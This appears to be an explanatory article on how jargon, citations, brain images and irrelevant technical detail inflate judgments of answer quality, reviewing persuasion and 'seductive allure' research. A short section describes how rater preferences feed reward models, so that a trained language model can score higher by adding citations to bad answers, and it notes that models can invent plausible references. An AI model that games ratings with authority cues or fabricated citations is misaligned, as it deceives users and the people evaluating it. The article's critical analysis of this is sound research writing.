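# Jargon, citations and technical detail as false signals of answer quality

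## Why do people use jargon and citations to judge an answer, and when does that mislead them?

People often have to judge answers they cannot check, such as a doctor's account of a symptom or a chatbot's reply to a question about tax law. They tend to rely on features that usually accompany good answers. Jargon, citations and fine technical detail are authority cues when they suggest expertise or evidence. An authority cue becomes a false signal when it raises a judge's rating of an answer even though the answer is no better. For decades, psychologists have studied how such cues sway people, mostly in research on persuasion. The cues now matter to AI developers too, because they train language models (the systems behind chatbots) partly on ratings of answers, so the features that raters reward shape what the models learn to write.

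A mock trial supplies a small example. A lawyer asks a biochemist whether anyone has studied what PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, do to animals. In one version the biochemist replies that a scientist named McConnell published a summary in 1980, and that PCBs caused liver disease in rats, mice, monkeys and humans, liver cancer in the rats and mice, and diseases of the immune system. In the other version McConnell's summary comes with the name of its publisher, the Elsevier Biomedical Press, and the findings turn into tumor induction, hepatomegaly (an enlarged liver), hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy in the spleen and thymus. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, asked four graduate students in molecular biology to compare the plain and technical testimony, and the students judged the information equivalent. (The match is a little looser than that,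 since only the plain answer mentions humans.)

To a listener who knows no pathology and cannot look up McConnell, the technical answer sounds like the work of somebody who has read the original paper. Whether that should count for anything depends on how often people who know the subject talk like that and how often people who don't know it do too.

### When a cue is worth using

Suppose that half of all answers to some kind of question are good, that 80% of the good ones carry a citation, and that 20% of the bad ones do. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a cited answer is good:

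P(good | cited) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Suppose half of all answers are good, and good answers are four times as likely as bad ones to include a citation. A reader who sees a citation can then raise the probability that the answer is good from 0.5 to 0.8 without opening the source. The four-to-one ratio measures the citation's cue validity, which is how strongly it separates good answers from bad ones. The probability also depends on how many answers are good to begin with. If only one in ten is good and the ratio stays the same, odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, and a cited answer is still probably bad, with about a 0.31 probability of being good.

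If bad answers carry citations as often as good ones do, the ratio drops to one, and the probability that a cited answer is good falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5, the same as before the reader saw the citation. Out of 100 answers, a reader who accepts every cited one now accepts 40 good and 40 bad, instead of 40 good and 10 bad. The reader has little reason to drop the rule, because the good answers haven't changed and cited answers still look the same. If bad answers carried citations more often than good ones, a citation would be a reason to doubt the answer.

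It can be reasonable to rely on cues like jargon and citations. A patient cannot rerun a clinical trial, and someone who believed only what they had checked personally would believe very little. But readers go wrong when they trust a cue that no longer indicates a good answer or never did.

### What keeps a signal honest

The gap between the 80% and 20% in the example can last only if something maintains it, because anyone with a bad answer gains by making it look good. Economists' explanation of what maintains such a gap goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies it to written job applications. Able workers find it easier to produce a strong application, so they put in more effort than less able workers, and employers can infer ability from the result, though imperfectly. If a strong application were equally hard for everyone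 to produce, employers could learn nothing about ability from it.

Biologists met the same problem in animals. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) contrasts the peacock with the sparrow. A peacock's tail is hard to grow and carry, and a healthier bird can support a larger one. A male sparrow's dark bib, which advertises fighting ability, is easy to grow, but other sparrows can test the claim by starting a fight, and they punish birds whose bibs exaggerate. In the simplest model of this, a signal does the sender no harm up to its true quality and is fatal above it, so every sender signals honestly. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) later showed more generally that an honest signal can harm its sender to any degree, have no effect on it, or even benefit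 it. A signal's honesty therefore depends on faking being harmful to the sender, not on the signal being hard to produce, as is popularly believed.

Jargon has mostly worked as a signal of expertise because using a field's vocabulary without mistakes used to take years in the field, and people with good answers had usually spent those years already. A citation takes seconds to type, but a reader can look it up, and a scholar who invents sources risks a career. Lachmann and colleagues expect signals that are this easy to produce to stay reliable when the parties' interests coincide or the receiver can verify the claim. They expect trouble in one-time dealings, when nobody can verify the claim, and when the gain from deceiving exceeds the likely penalty. A person who asks a question once, cannot check the answer and never finds out whether it was right is in that position, and imposes no penalty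 for deception.

Language models make both jargon and citations less reliable as signs of a good answer. A model can put a wrong answer into specialist vocabulary about as easily as a right one, so the vocabulary does little to distinguish them. It can also produce a well-formed reference to a work that does not exist, so a citation protects the reader only if someone checks it.

Galdin and Silbert found a pattern similar to the Bayes example in data on coding jobs from Freelancer.com, a marketplace for freelance work. They measured how closely each application fitted the job posting. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring an application one standard deviation more closely raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favor tailored applications, because tailoring reflected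 effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion among the workers hired. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market where applications carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Scientific prose shows a similar change, except that the cue becomes misleading rather than just useless. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analyzed preprints, the papers that researchers post before peer review, and scored the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243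 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. The study is correlational, it detects AI use imperfectly from the wording of abstracts, and its data stop in June 2024. Publication also depends on reviewers' judgment, so part of the older link may exist because complex prose impressed them. But the reviewers of the AI-assisted papers evidently judged the substance rather than the prose, as people can when they know enough about the subject.

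Whether people adjust when a signal becomes less reliable seems to depend on whether they see how their judgments turn out. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) also used data from Freelancer.com, and found that the correlation between a tailored cover letter and a callback fell by 52% after the platform introduced an AI writing tool. The fall was immediate and larger among experienced employers, and employers turned to work histories instead. Employers see how their hires turn out, but people who read everyday messages rarely get such feedback. According to *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), these readers still form overly positive impressions of the writers, even though AI writing tools are widely used.

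### Two routes to a judgment

The main theories of persuasion in social psychology distinguish between examining an argument and relying on cues. Petty and Cacioppo's *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986) describes two routes. People on the central route think carefully about the arguments that bear on an issue, which the paper calls "elaboration." People on the peripheral route rely on a simple cue, such as an expert source or a large number of arguments. The central route requires both motivation and ability, and people rely more on cues as either one falls. Even a highly motivated reader who lacks the knowledge to assess a message may have only cues to go on.

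Petty and Cacioppo argue that how comprehensible a message is affects people's ability to evaluate its argument. Jargon can therefore influence readers both by suggesting expertise and by making the argument harder to examine. In their model, the same feature can also influence people in different ways. For example, a citation is part of the argument for a reader who opens the source, but only a cue for one who just notices the citation.

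According to Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, people prefer to judge messages by rules of thumb, such as "experts know best" and "argument length equals argument strength," because these take less effort. They turn to careful analysis only if the rules leave them less confident than they want to be (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015, *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*). This implies that a citation can cut scrutiny short by supplying the missing confidence. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested the model's basic idea with a message that contained either two or six arguments and came from a likable or an unlikable person. Readers who expected to discuss the topic later responded to the number of arguments and ignored the person's likability, while those who expected to discuss something else responded to the likability.

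Chaiken varied motivation. Cooper and colleagues, whose biochemist appeared above, were interested in ability, on the assumption that jurors want to reach a fair verdict but may not follow the science. They recruited 54 people around Princeton, New Jersey, all eligible for jury service, and showed them a one-hour video of a civil trial. The plaintiff said that exposure to PCBs at work had given him cancer, and the two sides disputed only the cause. The researchers varied the language of the plaintiff's expert, as in the two answers about McConnell, and they varied his credentials. In the strong version he had degrees from prestigious universities, a post at another, 45 journal articles on cancer and the editorship of a journal. In the moderate version he had studied at obscure institutions, taught at a large state university and published much less. The defense expert always had strong credentials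 and always spoke technically. The jurors then answered a questionnaire alone, without deliberating. These are their average estimates of the probability that PCBs had caused the illness:

| Plaintiff's expert | Strong credentials | Moderate credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Technical testimony | 96% | 49% |
| Plain testimony | 53% | 70% |

When the expert spoke technically, better credentials raised the estimate by 47 points. When he spoke plainly, the less distinguished expert did somewhat better, but not by a statistically significant margin. Jargon also raised the estimate for the distinguished expert from 53% to 96%. Cooper and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that the credentials and the impressive language may have worked together.

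The experiment had only 12 to 16 people per condition, and the researchers assigned them in whole viewing groups, 19 in all, so the evidence is weaker than the headcount suggests. The verdicts also support the theory less strongly than the paper implies. When the testimony was technical, about 11 of 12 jurors sided with the distinguished expert, compared with about 10 of 16 for the less distinguished one. The paper reports p = .001 for that difference, but a one-sided exact test on those counts gives about .09. Jurors in all four conditions also did about equally well on a true-or-false test of the evidence, averaging 7.3 out of 10, so the study does not directly show that jargon kept them from following it. The pattern fits the theory, but the 47-point figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

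The theories have a mixed record in large replications. One prediction is that people who enjoy thinking respond more to argument quality than people who don't. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a test with 2,365 participants. Strong arguments persuaded more than weak ones, but the predicted difference between the two kinds of people did not reliably appear. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports a later test at nine sites that used an improved design and did find the difference, though it was much smaller than before.

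Other psychologists doubt that there are two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a single route, in which an expert's endorsement and an argument are both evidence, and people use whichever they are able to process. This fits the Bayes example, where a citation is evidence of a certain strength. The two routes also interact in practice. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) found that when a message is ambiguous, the credibility of its source influences what people think as they read it carefully.

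### How judgments become training signals

When people or programs judge a language model's answers, their choices can change every answer the model gives afterwards, whereas a juror's misjudgment affects one case.

Developers commonly show a judge two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Preference data are the records of these choices. People cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers use the data to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual recipe, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, ties the scores r to the choices:

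P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores best fit the recorded choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The algorithm usually penalizes the model for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. Developers can also prompt a language model to score or compare answers in place of a person. This AI judge can supply the preferences or the scores, or rank finished models.

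The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If judges picked cited answers because those answers were better, the reward model learns something useful. If the citations alone swayed them, the recorded choices look the same, and an optimized model (one that developers train or select to score highly with some judge) can score higher by adding citations to bad answers. This is one way the 20% in the Bayes example could rise toward 80%.

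### Four things that studies measure

Research on authority cues uses several outcomes, often under overlapping names:

- Satisfaction is how good, clear or complete a person finds an answer, usually on a rating scale.
- Belief is how likely the person thinks it that the answer is true.
- Trust is the person's willingness to depend on the source, including for answers that are still to come.
- Reliance is what the person does, such as acting on the answer or deciding not to check it.

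Someone may enjoy an explanation while doubting it, or distrust a chatbot but use its answer anyway because a deadline is near. In the mock trial, credentials and jargon changed what jurors believed about the cause of the illness but did not detectably change the damages they would have awarded, though the awards varied so widely that a real difference could have gone unseen. A choice between two chatbot answers is closest to a measure of satisfaction. The judge picks the one that looks better and usually doesn't have to act on either, so these choices can't show whether a citation made anyone believe the claim or skip checking it.

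## Does irrelevant neuroscience make an explanation more convincing?

Psychologists have studied mentions of the brain more closely than any other authority cue. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, published in 2008 by Deena Weisberg and four colleagues, gave its name to the seductive allure effect, in which people rate an explanation more highly when it includes irrelevant neuroscience. Later experiments mostly confirm that people without training in neuroscience find such explanations a little more satisfying, but the evidence that the neuroscience changes what they believe is much weaker. Pictures of the brain, which caused much of the early alarm, had little or no effect in most later tests.

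### The original experiments

The 2008 study included four explanations for each of 18 findings from psychology. One of the findings is the "curse of knowledge." People read a list of facts that about half the population knows, say which ones they know, and estimate how many others know each one. They overestimate this number for the facts they know. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might say that 80% of people know it.

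The good explanation is that people have trouble taking somebody else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation is that people make more mistakes judging what others know than judging what they know themselves, which is circular because it only repeats that people misjudge what others know. The other two versions kept these explanations but added that, according to brain scans, the curse happens because of frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge.

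*People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out that the added neuroscience counts as irrelevant mainly because it restates the description of the finding in brain terms. All thinking involves some part of the brain, so a reader who learns which part still doesn't know why the guesses are too high rather than too low.

In the original study, 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts rated how satisfying they found explanations, from −3 to 3, according to Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones, and Väth and colleagues give the average ratings as 0.88 and −0.28. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not experts'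 ratings. Experts found good explanations *less* satisfying when neuroscience was added. This is useful evidence that the additions were worthless, and so that the novices were responding to a false signal.

The students seemed even more susceptible than the novices. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, suggest that introductory courses may make the effect worse. But each student rated explanations both with and without neuroscience, while each novice saw only one kind. People who see both kinds tend to show a larger effect. The class was also very small. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, raised the related worry that the groups may have differed for reasons other than their knowledge of neuroscience.

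Bad explanations gained the most because they were circular, and "because of the frontal lobe" appeared to supply the missing cause even though it explained nothing. A good explanation already gives a reason, so another sentence adds little. People also have trouble detecting circular arguments in general, according to research that Weisberg and colleagues cite.

One of their own items, about the attentional blink (a brief lapse in attention), fits this account. Its neuroscience was in a separate sentence from the circular part of the explanation, and it had little or no effect on ratings. Several readers complained that nothing connected the brain areas to the lapse. The effect was generally stronger when the wording presented a brain region as a cause, as in the claim that the parietal lobe governs what babies expect.

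### Length, and choosing between two explanations

Adding a sentence about the brain also makes an explanation longer, and people tend to like longer explanations. Weisberg and colleagues separated the two influences in 2015 with four of the original findings. They padded the plain explanations with empty psychological wording to match the long neuroscience versions, and trimmed the neuroscience versions to match the short plain ones. University students and online workers then rated the results on the same scale from −3 to 3. (The abstract gives 322 participants for this experiment and 255 for the next one, but the methods section counts 381 and 260.)

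| Feature of the explanation | Average rating with it | Average rating without it |
|---|---|---|
| A real reason instead of a circular one | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Irrelevant neuroscience | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Extra length | 0.34 | 0.12 |

Length and neuroscience each independently raised ratings by a bit over a fifth of a point. The quality of the explanation had about three times as much effect as either. In a further experiment, plain phrases such as "brain scans" raised ratings as much as technical terms and the names of brain regions did, so the effect of neuroscience doesn't seem to depend on jargon.

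Weisberg and colleagues' experiment did not reproduce the finding that neuroscience helps bad explanations more than good ones. The statistical model that best fitted their data had no term for such a difference. The gap-filling account may be right about particular items without being a general rule.

Ratings of single explanations don't show whether neuroscience can make someone prefer the worse of two. So the researchers put a good explanation and a circular one side by side and asked people to choose the more satisfying one or call them equal. Someone choosing at random among these three options would pick the good explanation a third of the time.

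| Which explanation mentioned the brain | Trials on which people chose the good one |
|---|---|
| Both | 72.0% |
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Only the circular one | 51.7% |

People generally chose the good explanation over the bad one, including when both contained neuroscience. They did worse when only the bad explanation contained it, choosing the good one about half the time. In that case, readers would have done better to treat the neuroscience as a warning.

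The drop came mostly from the university students. Among the online workers, the 51.7% condition did not differ significantly from the condition in which neither explanation mentioned the brain. The students were also more likely to cite the brain as a reason to favor an explanation. One participant wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff." Some participants recognized that the neuroscience was irrelevant, including a student who objected that naming frontal areas "just states where the processing is occurring."

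Preference data also comes from judges choosing between two answers, so this experiment resembles the training of language models more closely than the rating studies do. However, no participant saw a pair in which only the good explanation mentioned the brain, so the results can't show how much neuroscience would help the better answer.

### What held up in a later replication

Väth and colleagues came to the question through a teaching exercise. Since 2008, biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen had rated the curse of knowledge item in a lecture on good scientific practice. Each student saw one of the four versions and rated it from −2 to 2. By 2022 the researchers had usable ratings from 887 students, with these averages:

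| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding neuroscience hurt the good explanation far more than it helped the circular one. This may be partly because the students had taken at least a year of university biology. The exercise also used only one item, and the results varied widely from year to year. A clear pattern emerged only after about 400 students, so the original class of 22 is weak evidence.

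The pattern surprised the researchers, so they ran a preregistered online study, recording their plan beforehand. The study used all 18 findings, in English or German, and collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people. Participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to senior neuroscience academics.

Two of the original results held. People rated good explanations above circular ones, and neuroscience raised the ratings given by people with little expertise but not those given by experts. The coefficients of the paper's final model imply that, for someone with only a high school diploma, adding neuroscience raised ratings about as much as replacing a circular explanation with a good one (0.70 in both cases, on the model's log-odds scale). The increase was a little over half as large for someone with a general university degree and close to zero for someone with a natural science degree.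 For neuroscientists, adding neuroscience lowered ratings. These figures are rough because they assume that the effect shrinks evenly from one level of expertise to the next.

But Väth and colleagues again found no sign that neuroscience helped circular explanations more than good ones. They had hoped to recruit 1,000 people but got fewer than half that number, so they could have missed a modest difference. They also put the neuroscience in a separate sentence in every item to keep the rest of the wording constant. This made the experiment cleaner, but the same arrangement seemed to weaken the effect in the attentional blink item. The replication therefore casts some doubt on the original claim about bad explanations but doesn't refute it.

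The gap between the average ratings of good explanations (0.89) and circular ones (0.20) was surprisingly small, and average ratings varied by about as much from one finding to another. Some of the experts gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3. An experiment that uses only a few items, as many do, could get a large or small effect partly by luck.

### Brain images

Before these replications, much of critics' worry about neuroscience was that colored brain scans in newspapers impressed readers so much that they accepted weak science. These scans come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity.

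*Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) supplied the main evidence. McCabe and Castel gave 156 students three invented news articles whose conclusions went beyond their data. One article argued that watching television improves math skills because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, then rated on a four-point scale whether each article's scientific reasoning made sense. Students gave higher ratings when an article included a brain image, but not when it included a bar graph.

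To test whether the brain image was more convincing just because it was more visually complex, McCabe and Castel showed 128 students one article with a brain image and another with a colorful map of brain activity that didn't look much like a brain. The brain image did better, but the evidence was weak. They reported the difference as significant at the 5% level, but its t-value of 1.85 gives a p-value of about .07 on the usual two-sided test. In a third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to catch criminals. Those who saw a brain image agreed more that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector. This effect was the largest of the three, at 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 and 0.20 for the others.

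The paper received hundreds of citations, often for stronger claims than it had made, but other researchers mostly failed to find the effect. Hook and Farah (2013), in *Look Again*, ran three studies with 988 people and found little evidence for it. In the first study, 180 people read short research summaries with brain scans, bar charts or ordinary photographs. The type of picture had no significant effect on ratings of the scientific reasoning. It did affect how interesting and innovative people found the research, and the ratings taken together were more favorable with a scan.

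Hook and Farah also compared people who think of the mind as separate from the body with people who think it is physical. In the first study, brain scans did not impress the first group more than the second. The comparison tested a popular explanation for the supposed power of brain scans, which is that many people see the mind as separate from the body and so are amazed to see a thought show up in the brain.

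In a separate critique, the same two researchers argued that McCabe and Castel's comparison was unfair. The bar graph in the television article showed only total activity in the temporal lobe, while the brain image also showed the activity's location and shape. The article's argument depended on television and arithmetic having similar effects on the brain. Two patches of activity in the same place are better evidence of that than two bars of the same height, so a reader could reasonably give the image more weight. However, even identical brain activity wouldn't show that television improves anyone's math. The objection also doesn't apply to the BBC article, where the brain image was compared with no picture.

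Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013, *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*) therefore repeated the experiment with the BBC article, which had produced the largest effect. They ran it ten times, with 1,971 people in total. Agreement was higher with the brain image in six of the experiments and lower in four, and only one difference was statistically significant. When they pooled their data with the original results, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original experiment alone.

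Michael and colleagues wondered whether the public had grown wary of neuroscience since the first studies. If so, written neuroscience should also have lost its effect. In five replications of Weisberg's 2008 study, 797 people rated bad explanations, and neuroscience still made the explanations more satisfying. When the replications were pooled with the original result, neuroscience raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). As a share of the scale, that is nearly three times the effect of the brain image.

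However, the two tests weren't equivalent. The BBC article was about brain scans, so even readers who saw no picture read plenty of neuroscience, and the image may have had little to add. An experiment that Weisberg and colleagues describe supports this explanation. Participants saw explanations with no neuroscience, with written neuroscience, or with written neuroscience and a brain image. The written neuroscience raised ratings, and the image made no further difference.

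### The pooled evidence

A later meta-analysis combined the results of 60 experiments from 28 publications. It covered text, images and mock trials, and excluded people with relevant expertise. Väth and colleagues cite it as confirming the seductive allure effect.

The average effect was 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating with neuroscience would be higher than a randomly chosen one without it about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if neuroscience had no effect. The true average may be lower, because small studies that found no effect seem to be missing from the published record. The meta-analysis found four unpublished studies, only one of which reported a significant effect.

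The effect also varied a lot between experiments, and about 87% of that variation reflected real differences between them rather than chance. A new experiment could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.22, meaning that neuroscience made explanations less convincing, to 0.72, which is fairly large. Without eight outlying experiments, the average fell to 0.20 and the range narrowed to 0.00–0.40.

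Some of the variation came from the design of the experiments. The effect averaged 0.28 when the same people saw material with and without neuroscience, and 0.18 when each person saw only one kind. (These figures, and the ones below for different outcomes, exclude outliers.) This is probably because people who see both kinds can compare them. In one experiment, brain images raised ratings by about half a standard deviation among people who had already seen a version without an image, but had no effect on people who saw the image first. Readers outside a laboratory rarely see the same explanation both ways, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to everyday reading. A judge comparing two chatbot answers is closer to the people who saw both kinds.

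Text had a larger effect than images. Some image studies, such as those with the BBC article, added a picture to writing that already discussed the brain, which limited how much the picture could add. A sentence can also present a brain region as the cause of a behavior, which a picture can't do without a caption or an article.

The effect also depended on what participants were asked. Among studies where each person saw one version, neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality and felt understanding by 0.28 standard deviations, but agreement with a conclusion by only 0.09. The meta-analysis suggests that satisfaction reflects how people feel about an explanation, while agreement requires them to assess a claim. People can also feel that they understand an explanation better without understanding any more of it. And adding a picture doesn't address someone's reasons for doubting that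 brain scans can catch liars.

The contrast between satisfaction and agreement is less secure than those numbers make it look. The researchers thought of the comparison only after seeing the data. Of the 18 experiments on agreement, 11 were the BBC experiment by McCabe and Castel and its ten repetitions by Michael and colleagues, all of which tested an image. So the weak effect on agreement and the weak effect of images are largely the same finding, and it isn't clear whether the effect was weak because the experiments used images or because they asked about agreement. A fair test would add written neuroscience to a claim people could reasonably doubt, and ask them about both satisfaction and belief.

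Verdicts are harder to interpret, because neuroscience in court can push jurors both ways. Evidence of brain damage may make a violent defendant seem less to blame but also more likely to attack someone again. If jurors care about both, the effects can cancel out, leaving the verdict or sentence length unchanged. Several experiments found that mock jurors who heard such evidence were more likely to choose life imprisonment over the death penalty, which lightens the punishment without releasing the defendant. In many of these trials, the state of the defendant's brain was also relevant evidence, so a change in the verdict wouldn't show that jurors were misled by a false signal.

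### Is the added neuroscience always irrelevant?

The same problem arises outside the courtroom, since people who rate a claim higher are behaving sensibly if the neuroscience is real evidence for it. The dispute is clearest over *Extending the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations effect to popular articles* (2017), a study by Soo-hyun Im and colleagues. They wrote eight short articles that applied psychological findings to teaching, and 320 online workers in the United States rated how credible the arguments were. Each participant saw one of four versions: the psychology alone, the psychology with a written neuroscience finding, that text with a graph, or that text with a brain image.

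Written neuroscience raised credibility when it came with a brain image, but not when it appeared alone or with a graph. This is almost the reverse of the usual pattern, in which the text raises credibility and images add little. The result held after the researchers accounted for participants' familiarity with education, attitude to psychology and knowledge of neuroscience.

Jarrett (2018), in *The public find articles about education more convincing*, doubts that the study shows a true seductive allure effect, because the added neuroscience findings came from real studies and arguably gave the claims independent support. For example, one article reported that people remember the answers to trivia questions better when they are curious about them. The neuroscience version added that higher curiosity ratings went with more activity in brain areas involved in motivation. The University of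 Minnesota, however, describes the arguments as sound and the neuroscience as irrelevant to them in its summary of the research.

Both have a point. The advice to teachers depends on whether curiosity improves memory, and a link between curiosity and motivation areas of the brain doesn't show that. But the link is some evidence that people who said they were curious really were, and the memory finding relies on those reports. So the brain result supports the argument a little, though less than a reader might suppose.

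Still, relevance doesn't explain the results very well. If readers had raised their ratings because the brain finding was good evidence, the text describing it should have been enough, but neither the text alone nor the text with a graph raised ratings. The brain image also showed where the activity was, but the location hardly matters to a teacher deciding whether to make a lesson more intriguing.

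Jarrett also notes that the versions with neuroscience were longer and that the brain images were more colorful, so people may have been responding to length or decoration. Length alone can't explain the result, since the text with a graph was also longer than the plain article but was rated no more credible. Color is harder to rule out because the study had no equally vivid picture of something else. It also had no version with irrelevant findings from another field, such as genetics. The study shows that a brain image can make an article more credible in some settings, but not that the effect depends on the image showing a brain.

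The relevance objection also applies to Weisberg's 2008 materials, though less strongly. The neuroscience in the curse of knowledge item attributes the error to brain circuitry involved in self-knowledge. An alert reader could take this as a hint that people consult their own knowledge when they guess at other people's, which is close to the good explanation. The hint would improve a circular explanation, so a higher rating would be partly deserved. But neuroscience experts should have been best able to take such hints, and across the 18 items they did not rate the bad explanations higher when neuroscience was added.

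## Which kinds of technical detail persuade, and when does jargon backfire?

In various experiments, people gave higher ratings to text that contained irrelevant chemistry, a meaningless equation or a graph that added no information. The seductive allure effect may therefore apply to technical detail in general, not just neuroscience. But several of these findings did not replicate, and other studies found that complicated language lowers ratings. The best evidence suggests that jargon helps a nearly empty explanation, but does nothing for a good one or makes it worse.

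### Borrowing from a more basic science

Talk of the brain might appeal to people because it is reductive, which means that it explains something in terms of smaller parts or a more basic science. To test this in 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, put six fields in order, with physics at the bottom, then chemistry, biology, neuroscience, psychology and social science. They wrote explanations for four findings from each field. Some explanations stayed within the field, while the reductive ones added irrelevant information from the field below. (Physics has no field below it, so its reductive explanations mentioned smaller particles or more basic forces.)

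One of the biological findings is that male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females, bob faster when another male is nearby. The good explanation is that the males are defending their territory and bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one repeats that they are looking for mates and that bobbing is common in the mating season. The reductive version of each adds that aggressive behavior is associated with high levels of testosterone and similar hormones.

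The researchers asked 147 online workers and 112 undergraduates to rate 12 explanations each, from −3 to 3. Each person saw only reductive explanations or only ordinary ones. Reductive explanations averaged 1.26 and ordinary ones 1.04. Length can't account for this difference, because the four versions of each explanation differed in length by at most four words. The difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation, far smaller than the gap between good explanations (1.76) and bad ones (0.53).

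When Hopkins and colleagues analyzed each field separately, they found a statistically significant gain only when neuroscience was added to psychology explanations. Ratings also rose in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, but not significantly. In social science, adding psychology lowered the average rating from 1.13 to 0.90. Participants had rated psychology as more rigorous and prestigious than the social sciences, so neither a preference for reductive explanations nor respect for the more prestigious field predicts that drop. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people generally dislike explanations at the level of individual people. Participants rated neuroscience highest for rigor and prestige, above even physics, which may be why adding it helped the most.

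Experts in each field confirmed that the reductive sentences added no explanation. In the lizard item, though, the sentence about hormones was the only part of the bad explanation that mentioned aggression. It hinted at the real reason for the bobbing, so a reader who noticed this had some grounds for rating the explanation higher.

Later attempts to find this reductive allure have failed. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* records a student replication in which the reductive information made no significant difference (p = .376). That project also failed to show clearly that people prefer good explanations to bad ones (p = .062), so it may have been too insensitive to detect a small effect. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It reports three preregistered online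 experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials, none of which reproduced the effect. A conference poster by Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023), *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, reports that it also made no difference whether the topic was politically charged or whether the readers were liberal or conservative.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that the effect is weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time. A single experiment could easily miss a difference as small as the original one, but now that three in a row have missed it, there is little reason to expect irrelevant chemistry or physics to reliably impress readers. The evidence for neuroscience is stronger because it comes from dozens of experiments.

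### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics into social science and came to suspect that researchers there sometimes used mathematics to make a paper look more impressive. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience of reading research. Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait, and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers.

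Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence, taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times, presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with the equation TPP = T0 − fT0df² − fTPdf. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

| Field of the reader's degree | Readers | Average gain from the equation, in points |
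|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All readers | 200 | 4.7 |

The gains in the last three rows are statistically significant, and so is the difference between fields. The most experienced readers, who had read over 100 research reports, were at least as impressed by the equation as people who had read 10 to 100.

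The table fits the idea that people are impressed by mathematics they can't assess, but as Eriksson acknowledges, people with science degrees may differ from the others in ways besides mathematical training. The experiment also didn't test an extra sentence in plain words, so it can't separate the effect of the equation from that of the added length. And a trusting reader could have mistakenly taken the sentence to mean that the researchers had built a model as well as collecting data, and thought better of them for that reason rather than because equations look clever.

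### Unimportant details, graphs and formulas

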